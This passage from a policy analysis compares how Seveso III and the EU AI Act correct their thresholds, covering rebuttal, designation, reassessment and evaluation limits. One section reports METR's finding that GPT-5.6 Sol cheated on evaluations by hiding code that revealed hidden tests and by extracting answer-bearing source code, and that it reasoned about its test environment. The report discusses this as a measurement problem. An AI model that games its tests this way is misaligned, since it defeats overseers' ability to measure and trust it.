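| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text only | Neutral |
| (e) Capabilities | Close to GPT-4o on many tests in DeepSeek's own results | For, depending on the reference model |
| (f) Business users | No reliable count for the EU; anyone could download it | Unclear |
| (g) End-users | Few at release, many more within weeks | Stronger after January 2025 |

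The reported cost covers chip rental for the training run but not earlier research and failed experiments, so it is a poor estimate of the cost of building such a model from scratch.

The decision would mostly have depended on criterion (e). If GPT-4o had been the reference model, as in the illustration by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 would have been a serious candidate. But earlier that month OpenAI had released the full version of o1, which worked through problems at length before answering and was much stronger at mathematics and science. If "most advanced" had meant o1, DeepSeek-V3 would not have matched it, and designating it on capability alone would have been hard to defend.

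In January 2025, weeks after V3 came out, DeepSeek released R1. It had built R1 by training the V3 base model further, which took comparatively little compute. DeepSeek reported results similar to o1's, and its app rose to the top of download charts. V3 and R1 could count as one model, because a provider's later training belongs to the same model's lifecycle. Their combined compute would still have been far below 10^25 FLOP, but the case for designation would then have been strong on capability and reach.

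By then, anyone could have downloaded the model. Designation would have required DeepSeek to evaluate the model, assess its risks and report serious incidents, but DeepSeek could not have recalled the downloaded copies or added safeguards to them. Without a notification before training, the Commission will usually learn about a model below the threshold when it is released. For an open model, that is too late for some of the most useful precautions.

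DeepSeek-V3 would not be a candidate today, because the leading models have improved a great deal. Suppose a developer released a model in late 2026 with 40 billion active parameters, trained on 28 trillion tokens using about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it scored 160 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, against 167 for GPT-6 Astra, the Commission would have a reasonable case for designating it under criterion (e). If it scored 145, the Commission would have to rely on the model's reach, which is legally less certain.

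Outsiders would struggle to identify a real example among closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter and token counts of their leading models. The Commission can ask the companies for these counts. It can also designate a model without knowing exactly how much compute went into it, since criterion (c) allows for estimates and compute is only one of the seven criteria.

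### Reassessment after six months

Article 52(5) of the AI Act allows a provider to ask the Commission to reassess a designation, starting six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission must take the request into account but can decide not to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

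For example, if the Commission designates a model on 1 March, the provider can file a request from 1 September. If the Commission reassesses the model and confirms the designation on 1 December, the provider can file again from 1 June. The Commission has no deadline for its answer, so the wait between requests may be much longer than six months.

The best new reason will often be that other developers have made progress. If several have released much stronger models since March, the designated model may no longer be equivalent to the most advanced ones. A large fall in the number of users could also help. Better safeguards probably would not, because the Commission does not accept them as grounds for a rebuttal.

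Reassessment does not help a provider that believes the Commission was wrong from the beginning, because its reasons are not new. That provider would have to ask the EU courts to annul the decision, normally within two months of learning of it. That deadline passes about four months before the provider can request reassessment, so a provider with both old and new objections must decide whether to sue before the Commission reconsiders.

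A provider whose rebuttal failed cannot use this procedure, which covers only models designated under Article 52(4). The European Commission's guidelines also don't describe any way to request a review later, after a rebuttal is rejected. The provider can sue within the same two months or ask the Commission to reconsider voluntarily.

Suppose two models have identical capabilities, but the first was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the second with 1.2 × 10^25. On the same day, the Commission designates the first and rejects a rebuttal for the second. Two years later, newer models are far more capable than both. The reason for keeping either classification has weakened equally, but only the first model's provider has an express right to request reassessment on that ground. It would make sense for the Commission to consider requests from the second provider under the same conditions. Parliament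 and Council may have thought that a provider above the threshold had already had its chance to argue, but it could not have argued from progress that had not yet happened.

### Whether open criteria make designation unpredictable

A developer can calculate in advance whether its model will cross 10^25 FLOP, but not whether the Commission will designate it. Six of the seven criteria have no numerical threshold, the Annex doesn't say how to weigh them, and the comparison with the most advanced models depends partly on what competitors release. A small company could budget for the lighter duties and then have its model designated because it performed well or attracted many customers. The company might respond by keeping the model out of the EU or limiting its number of customers there.

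Designation under Article 52(4) does not punish a provider for past conduct, so failing to predict the decision is not itself a breach. The provider should also be able to comment before the Commission decides, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an individual measure that would adversely affect them is taken.

Article 52 gives providers no grace period after the Commission designates a model. Chemical sites that come under Seveso III after a reclassification have at least a year to prepare, but a newly designated provider must meet the heavier duties at once, even if it has no team for adversarial testing and its security is too weak for a leading model. The Commission could reduce the problem by warning providers early, but providers have no right to an early warning.

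A better reply is that open criteria are needed to catch models that a fixed number misses. If compute were the only test, a developer could stop at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and avoid the heavier duties, however capable its model was. The same would be true of a published threshold for any other quantity the developer could control. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 show that a model can perform almost as well as the leading models with a third of the threshold compute, without any attempt to avoid the rules. A law that didn't allow individual models to be designated would therefore have a serious gap.

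The reply is stronger for capability than for reach. A developer usually knows from its own tests how its model compares with the leading models, and should expect the Commission's attention if it matches them. It is much harder to predict how many users, and of what kind, would give a weaker model an equivalent impact. The Commission could make this clearer through its power to specify the criteria by delegated act, for instance by defining "registered business user" and counting only those who actually use the model. It could do that without setting a fixed capability limit that developers might aim to stay just below.

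## Whether harmlessness can be proved for a substance or a model

The three routes for correcting a threshold compare as follows:

| | Exclusion (Seveso III) | Rebuttal (AI Act) | Designation (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | A member state or the Commission | The provider, with its notification | The Commission, alone or after a qualified alert |
| Who carries the burden | In effect, whoever seeks the exclusion | The provider | The Commission |
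| Standard | A major accident is "impossible in practice" | Substantiated arguments that the model presents no systemic risk | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
| Who decides | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | The Commission | The Commission |
| What it covers | One substance at every site in the EU | One model | One model |
| Can it be reopened? | Only by new legislation | The Commission can withdraw its acceptance; a provider has no express route after a rejection | The provider can request reassessment after six months |

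An exclusion or a rebuttal requires someone to show that a danger is absent. This is harder than showing that a danger is present, as the Commission must when it designates a model. One successful test can show that a model is able to write working attack code, but even a hundred failed tests do not rule this out.

This difficulty leads to an argument that no model could meet a standard as strict as the one in Article 4 of Seveso III:

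- An exemption requires proof that serious harm will not occur.
- The physical properties of a substance are stable, and they limit what an accident can release.
- A model has no comparable known limit, because tools, further training and better prompting can raise its performance after testing.
- So nobody could show that serious harm from a model is "impossible in practice".

The conclusion is probably right for any capable model, but it matters less than it seems to because the AI Act does not require proof of harmlessness.

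### What an exemption has to prove

Tests alone could never satisfy Article 4. Suppose that each trial of a substance or model has the same probability p of causing harm, and that n independent trials all end harmlessly. The highest value of p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, follows from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without harm, the probability of harm could still be 1 in 1,000. For a model that answers a million questions a day, that would mean 1,000 harmful answers a day. More trials would lower the figure but never bring it to zero, and the calculation only works if the trials resemble real use.

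An assessor can prove that something is impossible only with a limit that holds in every case, including those nobody has tested. For example, a tank containing 10 tonnes of chlorine cannot release 11 tonnes, and an assessor can know this without an experiment.

The first premise describes Article 4 of the Seveso III Directive well but fits the AI Act only in part. The Commission also accepts evidence that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, so a provider can succeed without proving that its model could never cause harm, such as by telling a nurse the wrong dose of a drug.

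It also makes sense to demand near-certainty before excluding a substance, because an exclusion is hard to reverse. The Commission can more easily reverse its acceptance of a rebuttal for a model, so it can reasonably accept weaker evidence. Open models may be an exception, because people may have downloaded them before the Commission reverses its decision.

### Limits set by chemistry

The word "stable" in the second premise is too strong. AMEC points out that most physical and chemical properties of a substance depend on temperature and pressure. Sites can store hydrogen as a liquid at −250 °C, as a gas at 10 to 900 bar, or bound inside a solid metal hydride. A vessel of compressed gas releases its contents when it bursts, but according to AMEC, the solid releases hydrogen only on contact with water.

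Hydrogen at a given temperature and pressure behaves the same way in every factory, so an assessor who knows the range of conditions can work out what it will do under each one.

The accident at Seveso is a more serious objection. In July 1976, workers at the ICMESA plant near the town stopped a batch of trichlorophenol, an ingredient of herbicides and disinfectants, partway through and left for the weekend. The mixture grew hotter over several hours until it began a runaway reaction, which speeds up from its own heat. A safety disc burst, and a cloud containing the dioxin TCDD drifted over the neighbouring towns.

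TCDD was a by-product. The process normally created only traces of it, but the higher temperature created much more. Someone who had studied only the chemicals delivered to the plant could have missed the main danger.

Under Article 3 of Seveso III, a dangerous substance can count as present if a site could foreseeably generate it after losing control of a process. The test in Article 4 is whether a substance could "cause a release of matter or energy", which covers more than a release of the substance itself. An assessor therefore has to consider what the substance could turn into, and reactivity is one of the properties the assessment must cover.

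Chemists can often calculate how hot a runaway reaction could get. If no heat escapes, the temperature rises by:

ΔT = Q/c

Q is the heat the reaction releases per kilogram of mixture, and c is the heat needed to warm one kilogram of it by one degree. If a mixture at 160 °C releases 300 kJ/kg and has a c of 2 kJ/kg per degree, it warms by 150 degrees, to 310 °C. The assessor then has to find out which substances could form at temperatures up to 310 °C.

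An unknown reaction would add to Q, so this limit is only as reliable as our knowledge of the chemistry. After the Seveso accident, researchers found that the mixture could start heating itself at temperatures previously thought safe. AMEC also warns that candidates for exclusion may be less familiar than substances such as LPG, which scientists have studied in many experiments.

The second premise therefore needs rewording. A substance can change, sometimes into something much more harmful, but its atoms and energy limit what it can become, and chemists can usually estimate that limit.

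### What can raise a model's performance after testing

A trained model's parameters stay the same until somebody changes them. But people can get much more capability from the same parameters, or change them at little expense.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, one of the Joint Research Centre's six studies from 2025, describes how fine-tuning improved a model's score on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80% of the questions correctly. Researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data and raised its score from 45% to 68%, using only about 2% of its original training compute. An evaluator who had tested the model before the fine-tuning would have badly underestimated what it could do afterward.

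Users can also improve results without any training, by asking the model to try again. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts help users most when they can recognise a correct answer, as with a computer program that either runs or crashes. Tools such as calculators and web search also raise the chance of success.

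A second study for the Joint Research Centre, *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation*, comes closer to measuring a stable property. It uses a method called ADeLe, in which a language model applies rubrics written by people to more than 16,000 test questions, rating how much each one demands of abilities such as logical reasoning. A tested model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. These scores help to predict which new questions the model will get right. Given one question that the model answers correctly and one that it doesn't, the prediction rates the first as more likely to be answered correctly at least 85% of the time.

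However, the scores also show how little a model's size limits its ability. The study averaged each model's scores across the abilities it considered most relevant:

| Model | Parameters | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-11B-Instruct | 11 billion | 2.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 2.85 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B-Instruct | 405 billion | 3.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 4.13 |

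DeepSeek made the two distilled models by training existing ones on the output of its stronger R1 model. The 14-billion-parameter model scored higher than a LLaMA model almost 30 times its size.

The ADeLe scale is also uncertain at the top, where the most dangerous abilities are likely to be. One proposal would tie each level to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3 and one in 100,000 a question at level 5. But according to the study, nobody could recruit enough people to check level 5 directly, so evaluators would have to rely partly on extrapolation and expert judgement.

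There are some limits on what models can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* treats sufficient pre-training as a foundation that later techniques build on, and cites research suggesting that reasoning improves markedly at about 1.6 billion parameters. It would be reasonable to dismiss the risk that a tiny model could design a weapon. But this limit on small models comes from experience with current methods and has already changed, whereas the limit on a runaway reaction follows from the conservation of energy. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are also usually far too large for it to apply to them.

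So the third premise holds for the models that matter here. A provider could test a model with specified tools and a specified number of attempts, but the result would not cover a user who had better tools or tried more often. Changes to the model can also make a result out of date. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, another of the six studies, describes two ways to detect this: comparing the model's answers before and after the change, or using a proxy such as the compute spent on fine-tuning. The GSM8K example suggests that comparing answers is safer, because 2% of the original compute would have looked like a minor change.

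### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

A model can be hard to measure even if nobody changes it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the task.

The model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

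| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

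METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how well a model does legitimate work. It makes less sense for showing that a model is harmless, because finding a flaw in a test system takes some of the same skills as breaking into a computer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the resulting 11.3-hour figure would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A provider that reported only this figure could make its model look less capable than it was.

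METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. If a model detects that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere. Chemical assessors do not have this problem, because a property such as chlorine's boiling point does not depend on whether the chlorine is being tested.

Although METR could not say how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could manage, it judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

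This finding is limited as evidence because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The finding also would not have supported a rebuttal, since a model can be among the most advanced without being significantly beyond the others.

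### Showing distance from the frontier

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a provider may need to show only that its model is well behind them. This is much easier than proving that the model could never cause serious harm.

Comparison also removes part of the problem of later improvements. If a new way of prompting helps every model about equally, the distance between them stays the same. This is why Hobbhahn and colleagues do not require evaluators to get the best possible performance out of each model. For their combined score, they calculated this formula from four benchmarks:

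Score = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

Here a, b, c and d are a model's results, between 0 and 1, on tests of general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), difficult science (GPQA-diamond), mathematics (MATH-level-5) and programming (HumanEval). With GPT-4o as the reference model, a model needs a score of 0.99 to count as having high-impact capabilities. Two invented models show why the distance matters:

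| | Weak model | Borderline model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Science | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Mathematics | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Programming | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Combined score** | **−1.09** | **0.63** |
| Score if mathematics later rises by 0.20 | −0.63 | 1.09 |

Both models are below 0.99 when tested. If their providers later raise the models' mathematics scores by 20 percentage points, the borderline model crosses the threshold but the weak one remains far below it. A provider only has to show that its model is too far below the threshold for any plausible improvement to close the gap, not rule out every later improvement.

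In Hobbhahn and colleagues' illustration, a general-knowledge score below 65% is enough to conclude that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, so a weak model would not need to take all four tests.

The comparison becomes less reliable as the best models approach the maximum score on a benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and thought in 2025 that the programming test might already be saturated. The best models can't score much higher on a saturated test however capable they become, so a weaker model may seem closer to them than it is. Its provider would then find it harder to show that the model is weaker.

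The objection succeeds against the argument as a whole, but it means the provider has proved only that its model is far behind the frontier, not that it is harmless. If the best models become very dangerous, a model two years behind them may be dangerous too, and its provider could still win a rebuttal. The argument about proving a negative applies in full only to a provider that accepts that its model is among the most advanced but claims that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason.

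### Measures besides compute

The Joint Research Centre's studies recommend several measures besides training compute for judging a model, but mostly treat them as additions to compute. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

*Training Compute Thresholds* tested how reliable compute estimates are by comparing 23 pairs of them. Each pair had one estimate based on the hardware and one based on the arithmetic of training, and the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The study proposes that providers report both estimates and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

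The study raises a greater concern about the threshold itself. Its forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. It recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

The study also considers a threshold based on training cost, and estimates that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. It argues that this has little advantage, because regulators would have to adjust the figure as computing became cheaper and decide whether to include salaries and experiments. It describes a varied set of benchmarks as more promising, since they measure capability directly. However, a capable model may fail a test because the evaluator used the model badly.

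The results also depend on the pass mark regulators set. The categorisation study tried several pass marks for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, and found that this choice mattered more than the method of averaging. On a simple average of ability scores, a pass mark of 3.5 would include both GPT-4o, at 3.90, and the largest LLaMA model, at 3.73. A pass mark of 4.0 would exclude both but include the distilled model with 14 billion parameters.

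*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes considering how widely people use a model. Some harms, such as those from biased answers, become systemic only when many people rely on the same model. CADE's article on the study, *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, notes that this could bring more providers under the heavier duties and require regulators to monitor effects such as misinformation. Using reach as a criterion would also make harmlessness harder to prove in advance, because a provider cannot know how popular its model will become.

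*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes combining capability measures with safety benchmarks, which test for particular dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. This could let the provider of a highly capable model argue more precisely that the model presents no systemic risk. But safety benchmarks are at an early stage, and a good result would show only that the tests had not found the danger. The provider would still have to show that better tools, more attempts or further training would not reveal it.

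## How often the routes have been used, and why so rarely

By December 2026, no exclusion, successful rebuttal or designation had become public. Either nobody has used the routes, or somebody has used them confidentially. Only some steps must leave a public record, so the absence of one is much stronger evidence that those steps have not happened than it is for the others.

### Notifications and exclusions under Seveso III

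Any exclusion is public, because Parliament and the Council have to adopt and publish an amending law. They do not appear to have adopted any exclusions in the eleven years since member states had to start applying the Directive.

It is harder to know whether a member state has ever notified a substance. Governments send notifications to the Commission, and Article 4 does not require either to publish them. The best evidence is the European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), the four-yearly report that counted 11,059 establishments. It covers emergency plans, public information, inspections, closures and accidents in 2019–2022, but does not mention Article 4. The Directive requires the Commission to take the implementation of Article 4 into account in these reports, so any notification or assessment should have appeared there.

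A formal case in those years is therefore unlikely, although one could have started after 2022. The report might also omit a company's informal request for an exclusion, because such a request has no legal status under Article 4. Member states will next report in 2027, covering 2023–2026.

The Commission's plans for the Directive cover better compliance, simpler reporting, shared lessons from accidents, and newer dangers such as batteries, hydrogen and floods that damage chemical sites. They include nothing about removing harmless substances.

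### Lead as a test case

Article 4 should be most useful after a reclassification brings a substance into the Directive. In April 2024 France raised problems that lead's new EU classification would cause under Seveso III. If lead counts as very toxic to aquatic life, its qualifying quantities are 100 tonnes for the lower tier and 200 tonnes for the upper tier. A battery recycler with 150 tonnes of lead ingots would then be in the lower tier, even if it had stored the same amount for decades.

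To start an assessment, a government has to notify the Commission and justify its view that lead cannot cause a major accident; raising a problem is not enough. A government would have good arguments only for some forms of the metal.

Its best argument would be physical form. Lead dissolves from its surface, and the surface area per kilogram of a cube or sphere is:

A = 6/(ρL)

Here ρ is the density (about 11,340 kg/m³ for lead) and L is the width of the piece. A 10-centimetre block has about 0.005 square metres of surface per kilogram, and a grain 0.1 millimetres wide has about 5. Other things being equal, a kilogram of grains would dissolve about 1,000 times as fast as a kilogram of blocks. If a lorry dropped ingots into a river, most of the lead would lie undissolved on the bottom until someone lifted it out.

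Fire weakens this argument because lead melts at 327 °C, well below the temperature of many building fires. Recyclers also melt it deliberately. The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris involved several hundred tonnes of lead in the roof and spire, and left lead dust in the surrounding streets. The cathedral was not a Seveso site, and whether similar contamination from a warehouse would count as a major accident is debatable. But a government seeking an exclusion would have to rule out such an accident.

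Some sites also hold lead as powder, so a request to exclude all lead would probably fail. A request limited to ingots would be stronger, but it would need binding EU rules on storage and would still have to address the risk of fire.

The classification may be easier to challenge. If lead were no longer classified in the hazard category that brings it into Annex I, the Directive would stop covering it without the use of Article 4, unless it also met the criteria for another category. Companies can sometimes challenge a classification in court. In 2022, the EU's General Court annulled the classification of certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens after companies sued. That case did not concern Seveso III, but it shows a remedy that Article 4 does not give companies.

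### What is known about the AI Act

Providers have probably notified models to the Commission confidentially. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, states that the AI Office has "received information" from providers since August 2025 and has held technical compliance dialogues with them. It does not give the number of notifications, but most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, so it would be surprising if none had notified a model.

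The AI Office's first formal requests for information support this. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while the legal website Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office must therefore already have had a view on which providers had such models. It could have based this on notifications, public estimates of training compute or both.

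There is no public trace of a rebuttal, but this is weak evidence that nobody has tried one. A provider sends its arguments with a confidential notification, and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its answer. Even if it were certain that no provider had filed a rebuttal, it might not mean much. Suppose providers had notified 20 models and each had a 5% chance of including a rebuttal, independently of the others. The chance of no rebuttals at all would be:

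0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

There is no public record of a designation either, and here the absence is stronger evidence that none has been made. A designated provider has new duties at once and may sue, and the Commission has a reason to publicise the decision as a signal to other developers. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the scientific panel and the new complaint tools but mentions no designation.

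No qualified alert has become public since the Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026. An alert would be harder to keep secret than a rebuttal because up to 60 experts would know about it, although the panel might have good reasons to keep one secret if it described a security flaw.

Article 52(6) of the AI Act should make much of this easier to check, because it requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date. The Commission does not appear to have published one. The duty is subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets, which could justify leaving out an unreleased model but would be a poor reason to withhold the name of a model that the provider already advertises.

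| Step | Record up to December 2026 | Weight of the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso III: notification by a member state | Unknown; the Commission's 2025 report mentions none | Moderate |
| Seveso III: exclusion | Apparently never used | Strong, because it requires a published law |
| AI Act: notification by a provider | Probably used confidentially | Weak |
| AI Act: rebuttal | No public trace | Weak |
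| AI Act: designation | No public trace | Fairly strong |
| AI Act: qualified alert | Impossible before June 2026; no public trace since | Moderate |
| AI Act: list of models with systemic risk | Apparently not published | Strong, because the duty is to publish |

Without the list, outsiders have to classify models themselves. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which checks training-data summaries, classifies OpenAI's Luna and Sol models as having systemic risk because they are large, technologically advanced and at the frontier. This classification is reasonable but has no legal effect.

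Outsiders could also use a list to look for signs of successful rebuttals. If a well-known model above the threshold was missing from an up-to-date list, the Commission might have accepted its provider's arguments. The model could also be missing because a decision was pending or because confidential information was exempt, but outsiders would at least know which models to ask about.

### The number of models above the threshold

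The number of rebuttals matters more as a share of the models that could have had one. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. This count is an estimate because developers have not officially published exact compute figures for closed models, as Digital Magazin notes. The number of models above the threshold has probably grown since, in line with the forecast Bertuzzi reported in April 2026.

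These figures are not a direct measure of notifications. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and a developer may never offer some models in the EU. But a provider may already have notified models that it is still training. So the number of notifications due so far could be well below or above Epoch AI's older count.

There is no equivalent count for Seveso III. The number of covered sites is known, but the useful figure would be the number of substances that meet an Annex I category and still can't cause a major accident. Counting them would require something close to an Article 4 assessment of each candidate.

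### Whether the thresholds are already accurate

One explanation for the lack of use is that the thresholds rarely misclassify anything. If so, few people should be asking to change them.

That prediction fails for the AI Act. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, preferably before the duties began in August 2025. It argued that the current threshold could cover models less capable than those lawmakers meant to include. Companies have an interest in lighter duties, but one of the Joint Research Centre's external studies also recommended 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B are both above the current threshold, although newer models are far more capable.

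Despite this request, the industry submission calls compute the most suitable quantitative measure for the time being, because data quality is hard to measure and the amount of money invested is an even poorer indicator of capability. It objects mainly to where the threshold is set and to the lack of an alternative for models that compute misclassifies.

For Seveso III, the best available evidence is the low number of accidents. In 2019–2022, the Commission's database recorded 87 events, of which 62 met the criteria for reporting a major accident. With about 11,000 sites over four years, the rate was:

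62 / (11,000 × 4) ≈ 0.0014

This is about one reported major accident per 700 sites each year. The Commission treats the low frequency as evidence that the Directive works well, but the frequency alone isn't enough to judge whether the qualifying quantities are accurate. Sites may have few accidents because their substances are fairly harmless, or because operators control dangerous substances carefully. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need accident rates for particular substances, including at similar sites just below the qualifying quantities.

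The lead case suggests that Seveso's scope can change in ways a government finds problematic. It does not show that the change was wrong, since molten lead and lead powder may belong within that scope. Accurate thresholds could still partly explain why the Seveso routes have been used so rarely, but accuracy is a poor explanation for the AI Act.

### Whether proof costs more than compliance

A provider may think that it has a good case and still decide not to make it. In simple terms, a rebuttal is worthwhile if:

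q × (1 − w) × C > R

C is the cost of complying with the heavier duties, w is the share of that cost the provider will have spent before the Commission decides, q is the chance that the rebuttal succeeds, and R is the cost of the rebuttal. Suppose compliance costs €5 million, the provider spends 40% of that while waiting, and the rebuttal has a 20% chance of success. The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.6 × €5 million = €600,000. If the tests, technical evidence and legal advice for the rebuttal cost €1 million, the provider should comply instead.

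These figures are invented. A large developer would often save even less, because it needs a safety team and secure computers for its leading model anyway, so adding a weaker model may cost little. If the extra compliance cost is €1 million, the same calculation gives an expected saving of only €120,000. A small company with one model just above the threshold has more to gain, so rebuttals should come mainly from such companies.

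Developers' behaviour is consistent with this. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code of Practice. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The safety chapter is for providers with systemic-risk duties, so companies that signed it seem to have prepared to comply. They can still file a rebuttal for a particular model, but signing reduces what they would gain from it.

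A rebuttal also requires a provider to give the Commission detailed evidence. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports an official's comment that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even through the mandatory summary of training data, while some smaller providers had been more forthcoming. A company that is reluctant to describe its training data may not want to volunteer its architecture, training methods and unpublished test results for an uncertain chance of lighter duties.

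Seveso III has a different cost problem because an exclusion benefits every company that holds the substance. Suppose 200 sites would each save €50,000, for a total of €10 million. If the evidence costs €1 million and has a 20% chance of leading to an exclusion, the expected benefit is €2 million, so the industry as a whole would gain by paying for it. But a company with five of these sites would expect to save only €50,000, so it would do better to let somebody else pay.

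A trade association could divide the cost among its members, so requests should mostly come from associations and concern substances held at many sites. The association would still need to persuade a member state to notify the substance or the Commission to start an assessment. No one has published the cost of a complete Article 4 case, so it cannot be compared with the savings. However, the contractors who wrote the assessment method expected that modelling conditions across the EU could be out of proportion to the issue. High costs are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for why the route is rarely used.

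### Whether other routes do the work

If people can get similar relief more easily elsewhere, the other routes should be in frequent use and the formal ones unused. The European Commission's report on Seveso III for 2015–2018 provides some evidence of this. Authorities had used Article 12(8) to exempt 4% of 5,090 upper-tier sites, or about 200, from having an external emergency plan. Another 5% had neither a plan nor an exemption. These figures include the United Kingdom, which was still an EU member.

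In some cases another plan, such as one for emergencies at sea, already covered the accident, but the usual reason was that the danger was limited. So authorities accepted such arguments fairly often when the decision concerned one site and one duty.

Authorities also used their freedom to set inspection schedules. They inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year in 2019–2022, down from 69% in the previous period, and scheduled inspections of the rest based on an appraisal of the hazards. The pandemic accounts for some of the fall, and several countries' figures overlap, so the change is not evidence that authorities came to see more sites as safe.

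These forms of relief cannot fully explain the Seveso record, because they leave most of the operator's duties in place. To leave the Directive's scope without using Article 4, an operator would have to reduce its stock or hope for a change in classification. Nobody has to publish how often operators reduce their stock for this reason.

For the AI Act, the obvious alternative to a rebuttal is to change the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the threshold among the parts of the Act that the Commission can adapt without a full legislative procedure. If one delegated act raised it to 10^26 FLOP, providers of models between the old and new thresholds would not need to submit rebuttals.

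The Commission seems to prefer working on the general rule. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that included a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note listed further work on the criteria for systemic risk as "de-prioritised", though it was unclear whether that meant postponing it beyond 2026.

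No change to the threshold had become public by December 2026. The Joint Research Centre's outside experts worked on the subject between September 2024 and June 2025, in close cooperation with the AI Office, so a lack of technical advice cannot be the main reason. The Commission may be weighing relief for weaker models against the risk of missing efficient but capable ones. A provider at 2 × 10^25 FLOP may prefer to campaign for a higher threshold, but it has to comply in the meantime.

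The industry submission also asked for an optional capability test that providers could use instead of compute. This would turn the main argument in a rebuttal into a general rule. However, the submission conceded that providers could not yet rely fully on benchmarks, because benchmarks saturate quickly and there is no standard approach. These problems also make it harder to prepare a rebuttal now.

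Another alternative reduces the cost of compliance without changing a model's classification. The third draft of the Code of Practice included "safely derived models", which a developer makes by modifying a model that has already been through the Code's safety process. The provider would not have to repeat that process if the new model:

- scored no higher than the original on leading tests of general capability;
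- had no changes likely to increase its capabilities or weaken its safeguards;
- created no new systemic risk that the provider could reasonably foresee.

For example, a developer might distil its leading model into a smaller version for customer service. If the smaller version qualified, the developer could rely on much of the work it had done for the original and would have little reason to spend money on a separate rebuttal. The industry submission proposed relaxing the first condition so that the smaller model could score higher in some categories, but not in most.

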